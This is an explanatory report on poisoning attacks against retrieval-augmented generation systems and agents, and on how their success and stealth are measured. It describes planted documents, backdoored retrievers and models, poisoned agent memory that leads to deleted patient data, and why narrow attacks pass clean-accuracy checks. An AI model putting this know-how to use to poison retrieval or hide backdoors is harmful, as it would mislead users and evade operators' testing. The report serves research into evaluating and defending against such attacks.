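# Poisoning retrieval-augmented generation without harming ordinary queries: how stealth is achieved, measured and tested

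## How RAG systems are poisoned and what it means for an attack to stay hidden

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that the system fetches when a question is asked, as well as what the model learned in training. Many chatbots, AI search engines and software agents work this way. Relying on fetched documents makes a system's knowledge easy to update, but it also gives an attacker something to alter. RAG poisoning means deliberately altering the documents, or the components that fetch and read them, so that the system returns a result the attacker chose.

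Researchers who build such attacks often report two results. One is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked queries on which the intended result occurs. The other is some measure of how well the system still serves clean queries, which are those the attacker did not mean to affect. This matters because if an attack spoiled every answer, somebody would probably notice and take the system down.

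### From a question to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and distinguished two kinds of memory. A language model's parametric memory is what training has stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and only further training changes it. The non-parametric memory is a searchable collection of text outside the model. For this collection, they used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million 100-word passages.

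A component called the retriever searches this collection. Lewis and colleagues took theirs from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates the task with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers it says the actor Sala Baker is best known for playing the villain Sauron. A keyword search would have trouble finding that passage because it doesn't contain the words "bad guy".

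Their retriever works on meaning instead. Before anyone asks anything, a neural network called an encoder turns every passage into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and the system stores all of these lists in an index. When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The similarity score is the dot product of the two lists:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here q is the question, p is a passage, and E_Q and E_P are the two encoders. The retriever multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training adjusts both encoders so that a question scores high with passages that answer it and low with others, even when the wording differs, as with "bad guy" and "villain". The retriever returns the top-k, the k passages with the highest scores. Karpukhin and colleagues had values of k between 20 and 100 in mind, while Lewis and colleagues trained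 their system with 5 or 10. The language model receives the question together with these passages and writes the answer, in this case Sauron.

The cut-off at k helps an attack stay hidden, because a passage that ranks even just below it has no influence on the answer, however false or hostile its content. A poisoned document, meaning one that an attacker has added to the collection or altered, can therefore remain there indefinitely and affect only the answers to questions whose top k it enters.

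Current systems keep this basic structure and add to it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a pipeline that splits documents into chunks, searches them by both keywords and embeddings, and passes the shortlist to a reranker. The reranker is another model that compares each chunk with the query more finely, and the final top-k chunks then go into the prompt.

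A RAG system's answers can follow its documents closely. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With an index from the matching year, their system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. Accuracy fell to 12% when they asked about the 2016 leaders using the 2018 index, and to 4% in the opposite case. They presented the ability to change answers by replacing the index, without retraining the model, as an advantage and called the memory "human-writable". An attacker who poisons the index changes the answers in the same way.

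### Where an attacker can act

The most exposed part of a RAG system is the document collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who cannot read the collection or query the language model, but who can add a few texts by editing Wikipedia pages, putting up a website that the operator later collects, or using insider access to company files. Attacks that change only the collection are called corpus poisoning. A planted text must score high enough to enter the top-k for the target question, and must then move the language model towards the attacker's answer. Data poisoning was the most studied topic in the RAG security literature that Mu and colleagues charted, accounting for 28.4% of it.

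An attacker can also tamper with the retriever's weights. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who trains a retriever with a hidden fault and publishes it for others to download. The language model is unchanged, so inspecting it alone would reveal nothing wrong. The attack still needs poisoned texts in the collection for the corrupted retriever to return. Zou and colleagues question how practical this attack is when an operator gets the retriever from a large company such as Meta or Google, and the same doubt applies to tampering with the language model.

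Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe an attack of this last kind called BALD, in which the attacker fine-tunes the language model to behave unsafely when a retrieved document contains a particular signal. The retriever may work perfectly in such a case, because the fault lies in how the model handles the retrieved document.

Attackers can also target agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Many agents keep a memory of earlier requests and their solutions. When a new request comes in, the agent retrieves the most similar stored cases and uses them as worked examples, so a false entry can lead to a wrong action. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) poisoned this memory in an attack they named AgentPoison. Their examples are a driving agent stopping suddenly and a health-records agent deleting patient data. Tran and colleagues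 group AgentPoison with attacks that plant documents, because an agent's memory is also a searchable collection. The kind of harm differs, however, because the poisoned entry supplies a precedent for an action as well as a claim about the world.

These targets also differ in when an operator can test them. A downloaded retriever or language model arrives finished, so the operator can examine it before use, but a document collection or an agent's memory keeps changing after the operator examines it.

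### How many questions an attack affects

Attacks also differ in scope, regardless of where the attacker acts. The narrowest attacks target only specific questions. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker lists target queries and chooses an answer for each, such as a claim that a certain company is facing bankruptcy. Every other question is a clean query.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, usually a word or phrase in the query. Adding the trigger can turn almost any clean query into an attacked one. AgentPoison and TrojanRAG are both backdoor attacks. The line between attacked and clean queries is not always firm, because people other than the attacker may type the trigger. In one scenario from Cheng and colleagues, the attacker chooses an everyday phrase as the trigger, so ordinary users set off the attack without knowing it. The number of people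 affected then depends on how often users happen to use that phrase.

Other attacks aim at all or most questions. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built 50 passages using one set of questions and found that these misled the retriever on more than 94% of questions about financial documents or from online forums. Zou and colleagues point out, however, that those passages were meaningless strings that could not make a language model give a chosen answer, even when retrieved. Tran and colleagues see a general trade-off between controlling particular answers and covering many queries. A wide attack also raises a more basic difficulty for the paired results, because if nearly every query is a target, hardly any clean queries are left on which ordinary performance could stay intact.

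### What "stealth" refers to

Authors in this field use the word "stealth" for at least four different properties, and often do not say which one they mean.

Stealth can mean that the system answers clean queries as before, or that the attacker's text looks normal. AgentPoison explicitly aims for the first: the attacker tries to maximise the share of trigger-free requests on which the agent still acts correctly, alongside the harmful action on triggered requests. Chen and colleagues also call their attack stealthy because a request containing the trigger reads like a normal one. The survey by Tran and colleagues uses both meanings too, and a single attack can be stealthy in one sense but not the other. The survey describes backdoors as stealthy under clean queries, because such queries do not retrieve the planted documents, but it also warns that effective poisoning often reduces stealth,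 because optimised texts tend to look unnatural.

Staying hidden can also mean leaving no unusual signs inside the language model. Some detectors ignore the wording of documents and examine the model's internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Others examine its attention, roughly the weight it gives each retrieved passage, to find passages with abnormal influence. Even a fluent poisoned document may stand out on these measures. Tran and colleagues review several detectors of both kinds.

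Finally, an attack can stay hidden because the person who reads the wrong answer finds it plausible. Cheng and colleagues assume this when they describe users as blind to the faults of a model's output. Accuracy figures do not test that assumption, and how well it holds surely varies with the subject. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the system names the wrong person as chief executive of OpenAI, which many readers would catch at once. In another, it favours one consumer brand over its rivals, and a reader has little to check that answer against.

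This report is mainly about whether an attack leaves service to clean queries unchanged. Operators can check this with an ordinary quality benchmark, and researchers report it alongside attack success. A test on clean queries does not cover the other three properties, which concern the attacked queries and the planted material. An attack might leave every clean answer intact and still be caught by a filter for garbled text, a detector that examines the model's attention, or one well-informed user. Conversely, a fluent false document that entered the top-k for thousands of unrelated questions would pass a reader's inspection but could damage the service badly enough for people to complain.

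### The paired test before RAG

The practice of reporting attack success together with ordinary performance predates RAG and goes back to work on image classifiers, particularly *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network but does not fully trust it. She holds back a set of labelled images and accepts the finished model only if its accuracy on them reaches a threshold. A dishonest trainer must therefore make the model misclassify images that carry the trigger without losing accuracy on the held-back set, because otherwise the model would be "immediately rejected". Gu and colleagues contrasted this with an earlier attack on collaborative training, which damaged the classification of one class so badly that a validation set would have exposed the attack.

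They reported results for clean and triggered images separately, as later papers also did. On handwritten digits, they built 90 backdoored models, one for every pair of a true digit and a false label. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a model without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the false label. They concluded that validation on clean images is not enough to detect the attack.

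In the experiment on US traffic signs, a model without a backdoor reached 90.0% average accuracy. Three backdoored models, each with a different sticker as its trigger, reached 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean images, and all three misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger sticker as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues called the averages comparable to the baseline. But in the model that scored 87.1%, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs had dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, while accuracy on the other two classes changed by less than two points. A customer who checked only the average could have missed this drop, but might well have questioned it after checking each class.

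The same paper also gives a reason to read the two figures together. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored model for US signs on Swedish ones and strengthened the backdoor in steps. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, which is what the attacker wants, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. An attacker can to some extent raise the success rate by accepting lower clean accuracy, and a success rate reported alone omits that loss.

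A few months later, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) defined the attack success rate as the probability that the model gives a triggered input the attacker's label. They also required high accuracy on untouched test data. They noted that most earlier poisoning research had tried to make the whole model worse, which is easier to detect. Their attacker could only add samples to the training data of a face-recognition system, not control the training, so the setting is closer to corpus poisoning. Around 50 samples among some 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%. They used "stealthiness" for a separate aim, that a person examining the samples should not notice the trigger, so the word has been ambiguous for about as long as the test has existed.

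By 2020 the arrangement had become a standard assumption. In *NNoculation* (2020), the attacker adjusts the training until the model stays accurate on clean validation data and reliably misbehaves on triggered data. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020), the victim downloads a model, tests it on a small clean set and deploys it. That paper also sets a stricter condition than BadNets did, which is that the backdoored model should give the same outputs on clean inputs as a model without the backdoor. An accuracy threshold is weaker because two models can each be right 90% of the time and be wrong about different images.

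Only some RAG researchers adopted both goals. The objectives of AgentPoison and TrojanRAG each have one term for triggered queries and one for clean queries, though TrojanRAG concedes that changing a retriever's weights inevitably does some harm to its normal retrieval. PoisonedRAG's objective covers only the target questions.

The original argument for the test applies best to a retriever or language model that an operator downloads, tries out and then accepts or rejects, much as the customer in BadNets does. It applies less well to a document collection, because an attacker can plant a text after the last test, when no one is deciding whether to accept the system. Ordinary performance still matters there, presumably because people look for a cause when answers in general get worse.

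## How attack success and ordinary performance are measured

Researchers test an attack by running the poisoned system on target queries and on clean queries and counting the outcomes. In a backdoor test, the two sets can contain the same questions, with and without the trigger. Most published results are one of these counts divided by the size of a set, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which set it refers to.

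### Target queries

For PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues define the attack success rate in a way that amounts to

ASR = (1/M) × Σ I(Aᵢ = Rᵢ)

Here M is the number of target queries, Aᵢ is the poisoned system's answer to the i-th query, and Rᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. I equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the successes. Evaluators must decide what counts as a match, and their choice can change the result by several percentage points.

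Accuracy under attack is the share of the same M queries that the system still answers correctly. This rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because the system can also refuse to answer or give a wrong answer that the attacker did not intend.

Researchers also measure whether the retriever found the planted documents. If the attacker plants N documents for a target query and the retriever returns k documents, then for that query

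precision = poisoned documents returned / k

recall = poisoned documents returned / N

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Papers usually report precision, recall and F1 averaged over all target queries. In Zou and colleagues' default set-up, the attacker plants as many documents per query as the retriever returns (N = k = 5), so the three values are equal. If an attacker plants one document and the retriever returns it among five, recall is 1, but precision is only 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. A low F1 can therefore mean only that the attacker planted few documents.

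Retrieval scores alone do not predict the ASR. Zou and colleagues tested several simpler attacks on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with Wikipedia as the document collection. In one, the planted texts matched the questions but contained no false answer. The retriever found all of them (F1 of 1.0), yet the ASR was 3%. Another attack used texts that stated the false answer, with nothing added to help the retriever find them, and had an F1 of 0.48 and an ASR of 69%.

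### Three success rates for agents

An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent retrieves a poisoned example, acts on it and causes the effect the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues therefore report three success rates for AgentPoison, one for each step.

The retrieval rate, ASR-r, is the share of triggered requests for which every retrieved example is poisoned. They chose this strict condition because some agents check what they retrieve. Their driving agent, for instance, uses a language model to pick the most relevant retrieved case, so one clean case could defeat the attack.

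The action rate, ASR-a, is the share of requests on which the agent chooses the attacker's action, such as a sudden stop, counting only requests for which retrieval succeeded.

The end-to-end attack success rate, ASR-t, is the share of all triggered requests that produce the attacker's intended final effect. For the driving agent, that effect is a planned path for the next three seconds that departs from the correct one by more than a set amount. For the health-records agent, it is a command that deletes data.

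The action rate can be high for an attack that rarely works. Chen and colleagues also tested BadChain, an earlier backdoor method, against the health-records agent. In one configuration, its action rate was 72.5%. But retrieval had succeeded on only 11.2% of requests, so the 72.5% describes about one request in nine, and the end-to-end rate was 8.3%. If R stands for successful retrieval, the share of all requests on which the agent takes the attacker's action is

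P(action) = P(R) × P(action | R) + P(not R) × P(action | not R)

For BadChain, the first term is 0.112 × 0.725, or about 8%. ASR-a is only one factor of that term, and it does not measure the second term, which covers requests where some or all of the retrieved examples were clean.

The end-to-end rate depends heavily on what counts as the final effect. For the question-answering agent, Chen and colleagues count any wrong or unhelpful answer. One configuration using Llama 3 had an end-to-end rate of 72.3%, higher than both its retrieval rate (58.4%) and its action rate (22.5%). Without any attack, the same agent answered only 47.5% of questions correctly, so about half of its answers would have counted as attack successes anyway. The increase over that baseline failure rate is a better measure of the attack's effect.

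The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%. This appears to be the retrieval rate, since the introduction gives 82% for retrieval and 63% for the end-to-end attack.

### Clean queries

Clean accuracy is the fraction of clean queries that the attacked system answers correctly. Evaluators have to compare it with the unattacked system's accuracy on the same queries, since 73% could be normal for a hard task or a serious loss on an easy one.

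Even then, the difference is a net figure:

change in clean accuracy = (answers that went from wrong to right − answers that went from right to wrong) / number of clean queries

If an attack spoils 50 answers and happens to correct 45 others, clean accuracy hardly changes. A researcher can detect these changes by running every clean query on both the attacked and unattacked systems and reporting the share of answers that differ. This resembles the requirement for identical outputs in the work on image classifiers. But language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the researcher also needs to measure how many answers change between two runs of the unattacked system.

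Another measure is the share of clean queries for which at least one poisoned document enters the top-k. It counts the queries the attack could have affected, including those whose answers did not change. In corpus poisoning, planted documents outside the top-k have no influence, so the share of changed answers cannot exceed this share, apart from random variation. This limit does not hold when the attacker has tampered with the retriever or language model, because the system may then handle clean documents differently.

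Neither Zou and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues list either of these shares among their metrics. The second would be easy to add because it requires only running the retriever, without a language model or correct answers.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests two corpus-poisoning attacks, A and B, with 100 target queries and 1,000 clean queries. Each attack plants five documents per target query, and the retriever returns five documents for each query.

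| Measure | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0/100 = 0% | 90/100 = 90% | 90/100 = 90% |
| Accuracy on target queries | 80/100 = 80% | 6/100 = 6% | 6/100 = 6% |
| Retrieval precision, recall and F1 | – | 450/500 = 0.90 | 450/500 = 0.90 |
| Target queries with all five documents poisoned | – | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Attacker's answer when all five are poisoned | – | 76/80 = 95% | 76/80 = 95% |
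| Clean accuracy | 800/1,000 = 80.0% | 797/1,000 = 79.7% | 720/1,000 = 72.0% |
| Clean queries that retrieve a poisoned document | – | 10/1,000 = 1% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Clean queries whose answer changes | – | 4/1,000 = 0.4% | 150/1,000 = 15% |

The two attacks perform equally well on the target queries. The conditional rate of 95% overstates the success of both because it leaves out the 20 queries for which at least one retrieved document was clean. The attacker got the chosen answer on 14 of those 20 queries and on 76 of the other 80, which gives an ASR of 90%.

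The attacks' results differ only on the clean queries. Attack A changed four answers, turning three from right to wrong and replacing one wrong answer with another. An operator would be unlikely to notice. Attack B turned 100 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, and replaced 30 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Clean accuracy fell by eight points, although 15% of answers changed. Another 150 clean queries retrieved a poisoned document without any change in the answer, but some of those answers might have changed with a different language model.

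Pooling all 1,100 queries would give an accuracy of 73% under attack A, compared with 80% without an attack. This seven-point drop would overstate the harm to ordinary queries, whose accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Almost all of the drop comes from the target queries, where the attack is meant to cause wrong answers.

### Two meanings of "ACC"

Many papers use "ACC" for accuracy, but some mean clean accuracy and others mean accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues define ACC as the share of requests without the trigger on which the agent acts correctly, so a high value means the backdoor does little damage to ordinary use.

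Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) use ACC differently in *GuardRAG*. GuardRAG is a defence that removes suspicious groups of documents before the language model reads them. They define ACC as the share of evaluated queries whose response contains the correct answer. Their main results report it for queries under attack, so a high value there means that the defended system answers attacked questions correctly.

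*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses ACC to mean accuracy under attack. It defines ACC as the number of correct answers divided by "the total number of queries". That wording doesn't specify whether the queries are ordinary or targeted, but the test set consists of 100 target queries for each type of attack.

AgentPoison has very different ACC figures in the clean and attacked settings. Chen and colleagues report 91.1% in one of their tests on the driving agent, using requests without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Natural Questions and report 1% on queries that contain the trigger. The tasks differ, but the presence of the trigger is the main reason for the gap, and both results are good for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues also report an ACC of 99% for an attack called Phantom on the same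 dataset, but there the high value means that the attack failed, with an ASR of zero.

The benchmark computes its three main metrics (ACC, ASR and retrieval F1) only on target queries, so they show which attacks succeed but not which of those attacks leave performance on ordinary queries unharmed.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier papers had used different target queries, which made their success rates hard to compare. It includes 13 attacks, seven defences and five question-answering datasets, and each dataset has two expanded versions. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a chosen false answer, three to make the system refuse particular questions, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. The standard system retrieves five documents and uses GPT-4o-mini to answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested six RAG designs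 that are more elaborate than the standard one, along with multi-turn conversations, retrieval of images with text, and agents.

For each dataset, they sampled 500 questions, removed those to which the unattacked system already gave the attacker's answer, and drew 100 target queries from the rest. The success rate without an attack is therefore zero, which avoids the baseline problem in AgentPoison's question-answering test.

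Most attacks worked well on the original datasets. On Natural Questions, the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever had an ASR of 62% and reduced accuracy on the target queries from 82% to 27%. A simpler attack that plants an explicit instruction to the language model had an ASR of 94%.

The 62% is far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same attack and dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the choice of language models. They could not repeat the original test because PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues' default model, was no longer available. When they used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the planted texts, the ASR rose to 84%. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the default partly because it was cheaper. They estimated that running this attack on one dataset costs about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1.

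How the retriever computes similarity can matter even more. The benchmark uses cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of embeddings and ignores their length. Switching to the dot product raised Phantom's ASR on Natural Questions from zero to 97%, and that of BadRAG, another trigger-based attack, from 35% to 81%. An ASR therefore applies to the particular configuration tested, and replacing one component can change how attacks rank.

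Success rates fell sharply on the expanded datasets. In the original Natural Questions collection, most target queries retrieved only one document that supported the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues added five or 30 such documents for each target query. PoisonedRAG's ASR dropped from 62% to 11% with five added documents and to 3% with 30. The ASR of CorruptRAG-AK, the most resistant attack, dropped from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a richer collection offers a simple form of protection. This may be too hopeful, because they wrote each added document for a known target query and placed the query at the start, whereas an operator does not know which questions an attacker has chosen. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that an attack's success depends on how many documents supporting the correct answer compete with the poisoned ones for the top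 five places.

Filters based on perplexity (how improbable a text is to a language model) or on the length of a document's embedding barely changed PoisonedRAG's attack success rate. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with instructions to the language model, reduced it from 62% to 5%. With TrustRAG, accuracy on the target queries recovered to 68%, compared with 82% without an attack.

Attacks were also less effective in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites the question before searching, and against FLARE, a design that skips retrieval when the language model is confident of its own answer. Systems that retrieve images along with text remained vulnerable, as did agents. All ten language models in the comparison were vulnerable too, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted clearly better than the rest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current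 models.

### Deciding whether an answer is correct

Each measure that counts answers needs a rule for comparing the system's output with a reference answer. The reference is the attacker's answer for ASR and the correct answer for accuracy.

The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to the reference. Zou and colleagues rejected it because it would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. They instead used substring matching, which accepts any response that contains the reference.

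They also checked this rule by reading the answers. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, in the test where the attacker had no access to the retriever, substring matching gave an ASR of 0.92 and human judgement gave 0.87. Substring matching gave the higher rate in eight of ten such comparisons, which covered five language models and two versions of the attack. It was higher by about three percentage points on average across all ten, and the widest gap was 0.96 against 0.88. Zou and colleagues call the results similar, which is fair for an attack that succeeds about nine times in ten. However, the researchers judged the answers themselves. They also compared only ASR, so the check does not establish how well the rule measures accuracy.

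Substring matching can also accept two incompatible answers in one response. In one of Jiao and colleagues' tests with GPT-5, the ASR was 13% and the ACC was 99%. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% of the responses must have contained both the attacker's answer and the correct one. A response that mentions the false claim to reject it would count as both an attack success and a correct answer. On yes-or-no questions, a program that ignores word boundaries would accept the refusal "I don't know" as a negative answer, because "know" contains "no".

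Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It uses the same formula as retrieval F1, with precision as the share of the response's words that appear in the reference and recall as the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. Token F1 suits longer answers, where two correct versions rarely match exactly. But it is a poor test of poisoning because an attack may change only a name. If the reference is "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman", the false answer "The CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook" shares five of seven words with it and scores 0.71, while the correct answer "Sam Altman" scores 0.44.

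A language model can also judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way to measure both ACC and ASR. Unlike the word-based rules, a model judge can recognise a paraphrase and tell a claim from its denial. But it also makes mistakes, and in the benchmark's standard system GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers it judged. A model's judgements need to be checked against those of human readers, as Zou and colleagues did for substring matching.

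Scoring errors matter more for clean accuracy than for ASR. A five-point error does not change the conclusion that an attack with a 90% success rate works, but it is several times larger than the loss of less than one point that Chen and colleagues report for AgentPoison on clean requests. The same rule scores the system with and without the attack, so errors that affect both equally cancel out in the difference between the two accuracies, but errors do not cancel if the attack changes how the system writes. For example, if a compromised language model gives longer answers, they are more likely to include the reference answer somewhere, and substring matching could then hide a real loss of accuracy.

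## Why a few planted documents leave most questions untouched, and why wider attacks show

Corpus poisoning does not change the retriever or the language model, so its effect on clean queries can be bounded without testing any answers. The bound follows from the cut-off at k, because only the top k retrieved documents reach the model. It explains how an attack on a few questions can leave a benchmark score almost unchanged, and why an attack that spoils half of all answers will noticeably change the score.

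### The retrieval bound

Let D be the original collection. Assume that a document's score depends only on the query and the document itself, the retriever compares the query with every document in the collection, and ties are broken by a fixed rule.

If a clean query's top k contains no planted document after the attack, all k documents come from D. They outrank everything else in D, so the retriever would have returned the same k documents in the same order before the attack. The language model therefore receives the same prompt, and it writes the same answer if it also uses the same random numbers to generate its text. With different random numbers the wording may vary, but each possible answer is as likely as it was before, so average accuracy on that query doesn't change.

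An answer can therefore change only if the query retrieves a planted document. If m out of n clean queries do so, then

|clean accuracy after the attack − clean accuracy before it| ≤ m / n

The change would equal m / n only if all m answers went from right to wrong, or all from wrong to right. It is normally smaller because some of those answers were already wrong, and others stay right because clean documents in the same top k still support them. In the invented example above, attack B got a planted document into the top k for 30% of clean queries, and clean accuracy fell by eight points.

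The bound does not depend on the language model, because changing the model affects the answers to the m queries but not how many there are.

A larger k raises m, because the top 50 includes the top 5. A smaller collection also raises m, because fewer clean documents compete with the planted ones. More targets raise m too, but at most in proportion. Suppose an attacker combines ten separate attacks, and a clean query retrieves a document from one of them. That document would also have entered the top k if the attacker had run only that attack, because it would have had fewer competitors. The share of clean queries that retrieve a planted document in the combined attack therefore cannot exceed the sum of the ten separate shares.

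### Where the bound fails

The proof assumes that the attacker only adds documents. An attacker who rewrites an existing page also removes its old content. A query that used to retrieve the page may no longer do so, and its answer can then change even though its top k contains nothing poisoned. For such attacks, m has to include the queries that retrieved the original version.

Even adding a paragraph to a page can change how the text after it is split into chunks. Zou and colleagues tested their attack on a chatbot that used Wikipedia articles split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. If an attacker inserted text into one of these articles, the later chunks in that article would begin and end at different words.

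Some retrievers don't score each document independently of the others. BM25, a standard method of keyword search, gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. A simple version of this weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If a name occurs in 10 of 1,000 documents, its weight is 4.61. Adding five planted documents that contain the name would reduce the weight to 4.20. For a query that contains the name and several other words, this might be enough to reorder two clean documents with nearly equal scores. The weight would fall by about the same amount in a collection of millions if only 10 documents originally contained the name. This side effect mainly affects queries that share rare words with the planted documents.

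To save time, many retrievers use an approximate index instead of comparing the query with every document. They search only some clusters of embeddings, or follow links from one embedding to its neighbours. New documents can alter the clusters or links, so that the search misses a clean document it used to find. Adding harmless documents can do this too, so a fair test would compare the poisoned index with one that has the same number of ordinary documents added.

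Reranking has a similar problem. A planted document may enter the shortlist, push out a clean document that the reranker would have chosen, and then fail to make the final top k itself. Counting planted documents in the shortlist, rather than in the final top k, would catch such a query.

Some systems retrieve documents partly through the connections between them. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) includes experiments on this kind of graph-based retrieval, alongside BM25 and embeddings. A planted document could link two previously unconnected clean documents and so bring one of them into the context for new queries. Other systems store summaries of groups of documents, and a false claim can get into a summary that the attacker did not write.

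A more general version of the bound covers all these cases. If the language model stays the same, clean accuracy can change by at most the share of clean queries for which the model receives a different context. A researcher can find that share by comparing the retrieved text for every clean query before and after the attack, without knowing which documents are poisoned. For an agent that searches several times, the comparison has to cover every search.

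### PoisonedRAG and 1,000 ordinary questions

PoisonedRAG's attack success results are now mainly of historical interest because the experiments used old models. But Zou and colleagues also tested how the attack affected questions they had not targeted, and the result fits the bound well.

The standard attack planted five documents for each target question, and collection size offered these questions little protection. With PaLM 2, the black-box version of the attack, which needed no access to the retriever, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, which had 2,681,468 clean texts. The ASR was 99% on HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million texts and questions that require combining several facts, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which consists of Bing searches and 8.8 million web texts. On the Wikipedia chatbot, which had 21 million chunks, the ASR was between 94% and 100% for the three sets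 of questions.

Zou and colleagues then drew 1,000 non-target questions from Natural Questions, in ten batches of 100. In the black-box attack, a planted document entered the top five results for three questions and affected none of the answers. In the white-box attack, where the attacker can read the retriever's weights, planted documents entered the top five for nine questions and affected four answers.

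The bound limits the change in clean accuracy to at most 0.3 points in the black-box attack and 0.9 points in the white-box attack. Counting the affected answers lowers these limits to zero and 0.4 points. The actual change may have been smaller still, because some affected answers may already have been wrong. Because the counts are small, the true rates could be several times higher, but they would still be far below the 97% on target questions.

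In this experiment, white-box access raised the share of planted documents that the retriever found for target questions from 96% to 100%, but the ASR stayed at 97% and three times as many non-target questions retrieved a planted document. Zou and colleagues do not explain why more non-target questions were affected. Text adjusted to score very high with one question may also score somewhat higher with others, especially when the retriever uses the dot product, which favors long embeddings whatever their direction.

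The share of ordinary questions that an attack reaches also depends on its number of targets, so the 0.3% measured in the black-box case applies only to an attack of a particular size. Zou and colleagues used ten target questions in each repetition of their main experiment. If they did the same here, each batch of non-target questions faced about 50 planted documents. By the argument about combined attacks, an attack on 100 similar targets would on average reach at most about 3% of ordinary questions, ten times the measured share.

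The 0.3% figure also comes from one particular set of questions. Natural Questions covers everything from mineralogy to television, so two questions drawn at random rarely have much in common. Zou and colleagues give one example in which a non-target question about the number of seasons in a Star Wars series retrieved a planted document about the number of Death Stars in the films. They attribute such cases to shared keywords or subject matter. In a collection on one subject, such as a company's staff handbook, shared keywords would be common, and far fewer clean documents would compete with the planted ones. A random sample of questions about the handbook might therefore give a much higher figure.

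### Questions close to the target

Another experiment by Zou and colleagues, which they presented as a test of a defence, shows what happens to questions close to the target. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each target question, and the system answered these instead of the original. The idea was that planted documents written for one wording would not match another.

The defence reduced the black-box attack's success rate only a little: from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The retriever still found most of the planted documents, although on MS-MARCO the share dropped from 89% to 70%.

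These results matter as much as the ones for random questions in showing which queries an attack affects. The attacker had listed 100 questions, but the attack also worked on most of about 500 unlisted ones, so the number of target questions in a paper understates the number of queries an attack affects. An attacker who wants to spread a false claim presumably wants it to reach everyone who asks, however they phrase the question, so it would be misleading to call these extra queries collateral damage.

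Many real questions fall between paraphrases of the target question and random questions, because they concern the same person, product or event as the target but ask for something else. In another experiment, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved documents were planted and measured the ASR on target questions. On Natural Questions, in the black-box setting, it was 48% with one planted document, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five. A question about the same subject as the target would probably retrieve only one or two of the planted documents, so its answer would be less likely to change. Its answer might also stay the same because the false claim is irrelevant to it. But this is an inference, because the experiment tested only target questions.

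Planted documents are less certain to leave other questions untouched when the system retrieves more documents per query (a larger k). Zou and colleagues tested retrieving up to 50 documents as a defence, so that clean documents would outnumber the five planted ones. The black-box attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell, but was still 41% at k = 50. Retrieving more documents weakens the planted ones in each context, but also places them in the contexts of more clean queries. The test on 1,000 non-target questions used only k = 5.

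### One planted document and newer models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, later reduced the number of planted documents to one per target question with an attack they call CorruptRAG. They argue that planting five takes a lot of resources and is unrealistic. They checked 50 Natural Questions queries and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five documents truly supported the answer, so five planted documents would outnumber those that did.

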